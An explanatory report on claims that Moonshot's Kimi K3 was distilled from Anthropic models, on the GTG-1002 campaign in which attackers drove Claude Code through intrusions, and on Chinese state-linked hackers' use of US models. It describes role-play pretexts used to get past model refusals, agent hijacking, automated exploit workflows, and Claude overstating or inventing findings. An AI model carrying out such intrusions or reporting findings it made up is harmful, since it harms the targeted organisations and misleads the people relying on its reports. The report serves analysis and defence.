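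One objection was that Moonshot had too little time to copy Fable. Anthropic first released the model on June 9 (Willison, 2026), withdrew it on June 12 because of the export controls and restored it on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). That gave Moonshot about three days in June and fifteen in July. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, said nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks (SiliconANGLE). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that building a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

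Hancock and Xia are right about the model as a whole. But a copier would mainly use another lab's answers in fine-tuning, which is much quicker than pre-training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter that the model activates, and K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Suppose Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on 800,000 answers, the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and that each answer had 5,000 tokens. The number of operations would be

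$$6 \times (104 \times 10^{9}) \times (800{,}000 \times 5{,}000) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}$$

A thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish in under two hours. Pre-training K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3 would take the same chips almost nine months. Moonshot could also have collected the answers in time. At its average rate of traffic to Claude between May and July, 800,000 exchanges would have taken three or four days.

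So K3's basic abilities can't have come from Fable, but Moonshot did have time for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers. That would have been risky just before a launch, and it would have left little time for further reinforcement learning, which made copied answers much more useful in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues.

Xia's joke is not a denial that Moonshot used Fable, or older Claude models that had been available for much longer. Moonshot did not comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". In the statement that CSET translated, China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases in the companies' defence. A short interval makes it harder to copy the newest American model, but it would also be expected if Chinese developers had been copying the previous ones.

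Some users reported that K3 called itself Claude. This is weak evidence of copying, as it was when DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT, because a model can learn to do this from web pages. Also, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, a person who asked Kimi its name online may have been talking to Claude. Researchers can rule this out by using their own computers to run the weights Moonshot released on July 27.

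When Brockman said it was "too early" to tell, he was talking about OpenAI's outputs, so his remark has no bearing on Fable. OpenAI later linked part of a copying campaign to people working for Moonshot, but said the campaign began in the first week of July. That was too late for it to have contributed much to K3.

### Fable or Opus?

Anthropic was in the best position to confirm Kratsios's claim. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked him publicly and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", but she offered no evidence about K3 in the remarks SiliconANGLE quotes. Two months later, Anthropic described the campaigns it had found since February as "targeting Anthropic's Opus-class models". Its report describes only one attempt to copy Fable, by Zhipu, which abandoned it. Anthropic also said it had strengthened its defences against extraction when it launched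 Fable, which would have given copiers another reason to prefer Opus.

The US agencies repeated the claim that K3 came from Fable in September, also without showing their evidence. No public evidence so far supports the claim, and Anthropic's report is hard to reconcile with it.

The report makes a better case that K3 learned from Opus. According to Anthropic, Moonshot extracted Opus's reasoning for training, and some of Moonshot's traffic between May and July came early enough to be useful for K3. However, Anthropic did not say which Kimi model Moonshot trained on this material. K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8, then a recent version, on the GDPval-AA v2 benchmark. A model trained only to imitate Opus would not normally outperform it, so Moonshot must have used something else as well, such as reinforcement learning, other models' outputs or a better base model.

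### What copying could add

Anthropic has made the strongest claim about the size of the effect. It said that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. If so, the campaigns were large enough to matter. But Anthropic did not publish the size of its student models, their scores or the number of exchanges it used. Those details matter because a weak student has far more to learn from Claude than a model that already performs almost as well. Rawat's and Javaheri's teams published their numbers, but they worked with small students, so their results don't show how much a large model would gain.

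The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and said that it significantly shortened development and reduced the cost of training. They didn't estimate how many months or dollars it saved. Just Security argues that copiers gain abilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them.

Computing is probably the smallest saving from copying. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reports that a peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, or roughly 5 percent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's training run. Even replacing that entire stage with copying would not have saved DeepSeek much computing. Copying could save a developer more in staff time and failed experiments, because another lab's answers show what a good solution looks like.

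The White House has been more cautious than the agencies. Kratsios conceded in his April 2026 memo that copied models lack the original's full performance. In Axios' summary, he warned of models that "appear to match" American abilities at a fraction of the cost. K3 was not especially cheap to use, at $0.95 per task on a standard set of tests, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But these figures are what customers pay, and they give little indication of what Moonshot spent on development.

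Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He points out that anyone can collect answers from Chinese open-weight models such as K3 and Zhipu's GLM. If fine-tuning on a strong model's answers were enough, other developers would easily have caught up with those two, but they have not.

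This is a good argument that copying isn't sufficient. It doesn't show that copying is useless, because the developers who failed to catch up may have lacked computing power or a large enough base model. Some developers do find it useful. The American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot may have used Claude in much the same way, though Anthropic's terms forbid it.

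Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers no longer need to query Claude or GPT. A Chinese developer that distilled from an open model might still benefit indirectly from American labs, if that model had itself been trained on Claude's outputs. This possibility makes any one lab's contribution even harder to measure.

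Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on competitors' outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, and that only its own improvements in algorithms and data give it a chance of overtaking them. The Next Web reported Brockman's estimate that China was about four months behind, which is consistent with a large role for copying. K3's first place in front-end coding is harder to explain by copying. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, which produces that ranking, told The Information that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". But the ranking covers a single skill, and K3 could have used reinforcement learning to overtake the models it copied in that skill while still trailing them overall.

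A lab also can't get a base model by copying another model's answers. According to Neurohive, open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while developers refined their reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's K3 is nearly three times that size. Moonshot needed a great deal of computing power to train it. Kratsios accused the company of getting banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, The Next Web reported. If he is right, some of K3's ability comes from those chips rather than from distillation.

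Copying probably shortened Moonshot's work on the later stages of training, but K3's size and Moonshot's own training probably account for more of the model's ability. This judgement rests on incomplete evidence, which Anthropic could add to by publishing its distillation experiments.

### What the models do badly

Test scores are another way to look for copying, since a model that learned from another's answers may share its weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in some of CAISI's tests.

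| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Maths (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

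K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 by 11 points in maths but trailed it by 10 in software engineering and by 16 on CVE-Bench. It can't have gained its lead in maths just by imitating Opus 4. GPT-5, which the agencies also list among Moonshot's sources, scored about the same as K2 Thinking in maths, so imitating it is a more plausible explanation. But reinforcement learning could also produce this pattern without copying, because software can check a maths answer much more easily than a hacking attempt.

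K3's results were uneven too. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested its hacking skills and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

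The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the tests revealed abilities that anyone using the public service could hardly have copied.

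The explanation is plausible, but it conflicts with Anthropic's claim that copied reasoning carries over to hacking. If it did, K3 should have been better at hacking. The carryover may be real but small. Moonshot may also have given hacking less attention than other skills, in which case we can't infer anything about copying from the gap.

### Do copies lose their safeguards?

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when another lab distils it. This must be true of the classifiers that block dangerous requests, because they run on Anthropic's servers and aren't part of the answers the other lab collects. Claude's refusals do appear in those answers, and a model trained on the refusals learns to refuse too. How much of this behaviour carries over therefore depends partly on whether the lab filters them out.

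The government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. That is good evidence that K3 is weakly protected against misuse for hacking. It doesn't show how K3 compares with American models as the public uses them, because the testers had disabled those models' safeguards. It also doesn't show whether distillation caused the weak protection.

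Anzen Research, which audited K3's safety, warns that some of the refusal figures it reported partly reflect the behaviour of the provider hosting the model. A provider may block a request before it reaches K3, so K3 can seem safer on a hosted service than it is on a user's own computer.

CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, which it describes as an attacker hiding instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Developers can train models to resist these attacks. Training a model on Claude's answers to ordinary coding and maths questions would do little to build that resistance, but a developer that copied nothing and neglected this training would end up with the same weakness.

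Kratsios's memo claimed that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". In CAISI's tests of political censorship, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. If copying had removed the model's neutrality in general, the results should not differ so much between languages. Chinese training text, or training by Moonshot to satisfy Chinese censors, is a more likely cause.

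Developers can also add restrictions when they want to. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to write politically safe answers to sensitive questions. A company that can train a model to avoid discussing dissidents can presumably train it to refuse at least some requests for help with hacking. Developers' priorities therefore explain weak safeguards better than distillation does, although distillation may contribute by letting a company build a capable model before doing comparable safety work.

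Moonshot's release of K3's weights matters more than either. Anyone who downloads them can run K3 without a provider's filters and train away its remaining refusals, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. K3's limited hacking skill reduces the danger, but K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to break into.

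## What happened in the hacking campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025?

In November 2025, eight months before Moonshot released K3, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack real organisations with little human help. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from Anthropic, and much of the later argument has been about how far to trust its account.

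### About thirty targets, a handful of intrusions

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that this was within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026). Anthropic took another ten days to map the operation and closed accounts as it found them, so some of the attackers' accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities, and published its report on November 13.

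The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Graham described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and has not given an exact number or named a victim. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent, which would mean three to five organisations. It suggested that either the targets' defences had worked well or the AI-driven approach had serious limits. It is hard to tell which without a success rate for similar attacks run by people.

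Some accounts confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by incorrectly saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

Anthropic added details in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) says that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries, and that Claude had prepared tens of thousands of proprietary records for removal. In the paper's study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic designed the scoring system, which gives more points for using coding agents, so the score doesn't independently measure the harm.

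### Where people decided

The operators built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A person entered a target, and the framework gave tasks to several copies of Claude. The table shows how Anthropic's report divides the work.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Surveyed several targets' systems at once and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings and decided whether to attack |
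| Intrusion | Attempted to break in, then explored the network and collected login details | Approved the attack and the use of stolen login details |
| Sorting stolen data | Searched databases and ranked their contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented each step | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimated in its summary of the report that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that Claude would list the systems it had found at a target and then wait for a person to review the list.

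Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on the last step of the theft. In an example in the November report, Claude downloads the results of a database search on its own, and a person then approves what to take. Guru and her co-authors wrote that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. The two accounts may describe different intrusions, but people do more of the consequential work in the later account.

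The November report also gives two descriptions of what coordinated the attack. In one passage, Claude splits the attack into tasks. In another, Claude carries out technical steps inside a larger program, and the program itself tracks progress and moves the attack from stage to stage. The second description gives more credit to the people who wrote the program. Klein supported it when he said that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

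### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but its descriptions of that work differ. The figure covers "tactical operations" in the report, the whole campaign in the summary, and work that previously required people in Graham's spoken testimony. According to the report, Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation.

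Anthropic's estimate that people did 10 to 20 percent of the work does not seem to be a share of time. In one of the report's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spends two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database and a person spends five to twenty minutes. People therefore account for about 1 to 14 percent of the total time, mostly below Anthropic's estimate. The estimate can't be a share of requests either, because a few human decisions among thousands of requests would be less than 1 percent. Anthropic must have given some tasks more weight than others, but it hasn't explained how.

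Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That fits the percentage, since one manager is about 9 percent of a group of eleven. But Graham used the percentage to illustrate the team estimate, so the two figures may not be independent.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is best read as Claude's rough share of the hands-on steps once the framework was running. It is probably too high as a share of all the labour behind the campaign, because Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. Its logs would not include most of the work programmers did to build the framework, or anything done by the teams that apparently took over access to the victims' networks.

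Critics said the report had overstated Claude's autonomy. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but complained that it hadn't shown how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was. She also wrote that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done.

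Klein conceded to CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but said the operator had still been able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically". In *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story published in The Star, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly thought the case showed that hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI, although "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

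Easterly's question about ordinary software is harder to answer, because it concerns how much Claude added beyond what existing tools could do. If a conventional scanner could have done half of Claude's tasks just as well, Claude's contribution would be much smaller than 80 to 90 percent.

### Invented results and a corrected speed

Anthropic said that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up. Claude reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

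The admission makes the report more believable, but it is hard to reconcile with the report's examples of a person reviewing hours of Claude's work in only minutes. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic suggests, or they did some of the checking where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Anthropic's summary first said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is probably hundreds of times slower. The full report gave the lower rate.

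Even the corrected rate is faster than a person could manage by hand. The report treats this as proof that the attackers relied on an autonomous model rather than simply asking Claude for help. The speed does show that a computer was issuing the requests, but a simple script can send several a second, so the rate can't show whether Claude or the hackers' own program chose the next step.

### The missing indicators

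Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for the campaign. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that security companies often publish with their threat reports so that other organisations can look for them in their own systems.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quoted djnn, an offensive security specialist, who complained that Anthropic had not said who was at risk or how a defender could recognise an AI agent in a network. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators in an October 2025 report on another hacking group with suspected links to China.

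Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said the indicators were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other frontier labs.

Private sharing may have protected the organisations the same hackers were most likely to target. It did not help a hospital or small company outside those agreements, and it left independent researchers unable to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic also did not answer technical questions from the news site BleepingComputer, according to the copy of the site's article in the AI Incident Database. Some secrecy was reasonable, since publishing a full list of technical details might have exposed victims or shown the hackers what Anthropic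 had noticed. But Anthropic had already closed the accounts, so publishing a short list of old network addresses would probably have done little harm.

### The case for a Chinese state group

Anthropic's summary expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but neither the summary nor the full report explained why. Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons:

- The group's network infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
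- Its choice of targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.
- The operators mostly worked from 9 am to 6 pm Chinese time, took lunch breaks and stopped at weekends.
- They were inactive on a Chinese holiday.

The working hours are weak evidence. They suggest that the hackers were people with regular jobs, but Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines share China's time zone, and a careful group could imitate a Chinese schedule. A pause on a specifically Chinese holiday is stronger evidence, but neither man named the holiday, so outsiders can't compare it with the dates of the campaign. The overlap in infrastructure may be the best evidence of these and is what outsiders most need to see, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

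Anthropic's wording has also varied. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group, which sounds more specific than "state-sponsored", although the reasons he gave did not show who had given the orders. In September 2026, Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That is more cautious than Graham's statement, but it may not mean the company had become less certain, because it used "suspected" for state groups throughout that report.

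Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build something privately. She suggested they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. The security researcher known as The Grugq also questioned why hackers from a country doing so well in AI would "have to use Anthropic".

Graham answered that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working through long tasks. This explanation is simpler than Saade's and fits better with Graham's statement that the operators went to great lengths to hide their location and intentions. They would have had little reason to do that if they wanted publicity.

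### Ordinary tools

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", though he accepted that AI was "a super boost".

Anthropic did not dispute the facts. It reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software, and Graham testified that they had used no fundamentally new attack technique. But Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a group can get these results by combining free tools with a commercial model, others can copy the approach without inventing anything.

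Defenders who already watch for these tools should still be able to detect them when an AI runs them. But they may have less time to react, and may face more attacks if one operator can handle many targets. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, testified at the same hearing that the techniques may not have been new, but that using AI to coordinate them was "a critical development".

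Independent experiments show that AI could do this kind of hacking around September 2025, which makes Anthropic's account technically plausible. CyberScoop reported that New York University researchers had used a public version of ChatGPT in a similar framework to automate much of a ransomware attack. Coates cited a Stanford test on a live network in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers, and 82 percent of the weaknesses it reported were genuine. The experiments do not show who used Claude in the campaign or how many organisations they broke into.

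Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could "now potentially" mount similar attacks went further than this case supports. By Anthropic's own account, GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and skilled people had to build the framework first.

### LeCun and the charge of regulatory capture

After the report appeared, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture usually means that a company shapes the rules in its own favour. In the same reply, LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. David Sacks has also accused Anthropic of pursuing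 regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had released open-weight models that such rules might restrict. He did not name a specific error in the report. The November report recommended that companies share more information about threats, improve detection and strengthen their safeguards, but it did not ask for limits on open models.

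Anthropic used the case politically a month later. Graham asked Congress to write government testing of AI models into law and recommended transparency standards for the largest developers. He also argued for strict limits on chip exports to China. He said such limits had held back Chinese AI, so the hackers had to use an American model and Anthropic could catch them. If China caught up, he warned, "we simply won't see the attacks coming."

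The case supports only part of that argument. Anthropic could see the hackers because they used its service, but their choice of Claude doesn't show that they had no workable alternative, let alone that chip controls were the reason. LeCun was right that the report would help Anthropic's lobbying, though Anthropic asked for something different from what he feared. Neither point shows whether the report was accurate.

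### Congress repeats the report

On November 26, three Republican committee chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) relied on Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article, and repeated the claim that the attack had run largely without human intervention. The accompanying press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), described the operation more cautiously in its title, as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

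Democratic Senator Hassan and Republican Senator Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director on December 2. MeriTalk quotes their letter as saying that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". That overstates Anthropic's account, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Graham, not Amodei, represented Anthropic at the hearing on December 17. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that members discussed no concrete legislative proposals. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican from Texas, asked what would happen if AI replaced the people who had helped discover the attack. Graham said that automated systems had flagged the attack, but that they would have done so sooner if Anthropic had known the users were in China. The ownership rule Anthropic had announced in September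 could do little against users who hid their identity and location.

The attention from Congress added no new evidence. SC Media reported that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, and none appears to have done so since. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the campaign as the work of a "likely China nexus" group, but its entry draws on Anthropic's report and so is not independent confirmation. No security company appears to have published its own evidence either, although those that received the private indicators may have been able to check parts of the account.

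China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation on November 14. Its spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. Lin offered no evidence against Anthropic's account, although The Star used the word "refuted" in its headline. The most useful confirmation would come from a victim describing what it found in its own network.

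### The same method, ten months later

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the method it had described in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It found the method among suspected state groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build itself. If this account is right, Anthropic's warning about less experienced groups, which was overstated in 2025, came true within a year. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

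The claim covers only attackers whom Anthropic investigated, and the company said it had selected notable and novel cases. The claim therefore shows that very different kinds of attackers now work this way, but not how many do. The June study gives a better idea of the numbers, although it covers an earlier period, from March 2025 to March 2026. Only 54 of its 832 banned accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude to move between systems inside a victim's network, while 69 percent had used it to develop malware or other tools.

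Guru and colleagues did find a shift towards more dangerous use. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise. They included only accounts for which they had detailed information, so the percentages may not apply to everyone who misuses Claude.

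## What else is known about Chinese state-linked hackers' use of US models?

American labs had been finding Chinese state-linked hackers among their users for 21 months before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. At first these hackers used the models much as an office worker might. By 2026 some were letting models carry out parts of their attacks, as were Russian spies, North Korean groups and ordinary criminals.

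### February 2024: translation and debugging

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) was the first joint disclosure of this kind. OpenAI and Microsoft had found five state-affiliated groups using OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The companies linked two of the groups to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia.

One of the Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and wrote text that was probably for phishing. The other, Salmon Typhoon, translated technical papers, looked up public information about intelligence agencies and asked about common ways to hide a running program. The other countries' groups did similar things. The Russian one, for example, mostly researched satellite communications and radar imaging.

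The Record reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks" that used the models. Microsoft called Charcoal Typhoon's use "limited exploration", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft was not a neutral source, because it was a major investor in OpenAI. But it tracks hacking groups through its own security work and knew both Chinese groups from earlier attacks, which makes the attribution stronger than one based on OpenAI's accounts alone.

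### From advice to agents

OpenAI's later reports contain relatively little about Chinese hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes two operations that apparently came from China, but one concerned surveillance and the other produced anti-American articles in Spanish. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Chinese-language accounts had sought help with phishing.

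Google has also published information on hacking in its regular reports on the misuse of its Gemini models. In early 2025 the examples were still basic. Computer Weekly describes a hacking group that got Gemini to write a short Python script for converting encoded text. Gemini refused to write the same script in another language, and then refused to help with a tool for flooding websites with traffic, so the group gave up.

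In August 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese organisations. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that had used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion campaign, including researching its targets and phishing techniques. Google's next report, in February 2026, described the Chinese group TEMP.Hex using AI to compile information on people in Pakistan, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

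Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes more technical uses. A group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert auditing a router, so that a request for hacking help would look legitimate. APT27 used Gemini to develop software that probably managed a network of relay devices for hiding an attack's origin. Google inferred this from a setting that passed traffic through three devices, since an ordinary VPN normally uses one.

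Google says a third, unnamed group, which it suspects was Chinese, went further by using two AI hacking tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. With these tools, the model itself chose which scanner to run next and checked whether the weaknesses it found were real. Google did not say which model the group used or whether it broke in.

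Hackers had therefore gone from asking models for advice to having them do some of the work. But Google wrote in the same report that research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses. In September 2026, Google described a Chinese espionage group that had used Gemini to design a system for automating the early stages of an intrusion. The group tried to build the system but got no further, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Labs also tend to publish their most striking cases, so the record shows the most advanced uses of AI better than typical ones.

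### The Changsha group

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-10007, the most detailed Chinese hacking case since GTG-1002. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

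The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Anthropic described three successes. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It reached a retailer's production systems and showed it could change them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

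Its search for new software flaws was more unusual. The operators loaded the software of security and network devices into a decompiler, which turns machine code into something closer to readable source code. Claude then analyzed the result, sometimes over thousands of steps, and suggested where the software might be vulnerable. It wrote code to exploit each suspected flaw, tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab, and revised it until it worked. The process could continue while the operators were away.

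In one month, one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Some may not be real, because Claude had invented some of its findings for GTG-1002. In a separate effort, however, the Changsha group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its lab. Anthropic did not name the product or say whether its maker had fixed the flaws. The group also tried to use exploits against government organisations that owned the kinds of devices it had studied.

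Anthropic called this a "sustained espionage operation" but did not attribute it to the Chinese state. The best evidence for a state link is what the group collected. Thirteen scheduled AI agents downloaded public material such as American military documents and contract notices, and another program summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. The group also surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. An ordinary criminal would have little use for military doctrine, but a small company hoping to sell intelligence to the government might collect it without an official order.

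The hands-on intrusions, however, suggest that the operators were not directed by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says they concentrated this work "exclusively on domestic China victims", and such a service would more likely have had them follow up on the foreign governments their software had surveyed. Students who wanted practice, or something to show an employer, might well start with companies at home. China's domestic security agencies could also have an interest in Chinese companies, but Anthropic reported no instructions or payments from any agency.

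It is also unclear how the Southeast Asian citizens' records relate to the rest of the case. An automated workflow may have retrieved them without a person working inside the agency's network, but Anthropic did not explain this. The published evidence only weakly links the case to the Chinese state. It shows much more clearly that a few people early in their careers can run a large hacking operation with AI.

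### Police, spies and weapons designers

Anthropic had better evidence of Chinese state involvement in surveillance than in hacking. In one case, it linked accounts to a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The bureau used Claude to prepare briefings on dissidents abroad, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote a manual on how to prepare such briefings with AI.

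Another operator, who did not speak Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The operator also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage. Anthropic believed the operation served Chinese state interests, but had only low confidence that the operator was a state security contractor rather than an official. In a third case, Anthropic had medium confidence that a contractor was producing briefings on dissidents for government clients.

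The report also covers three cases of weapons work linked to China. One user built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Account data and the user's requests pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

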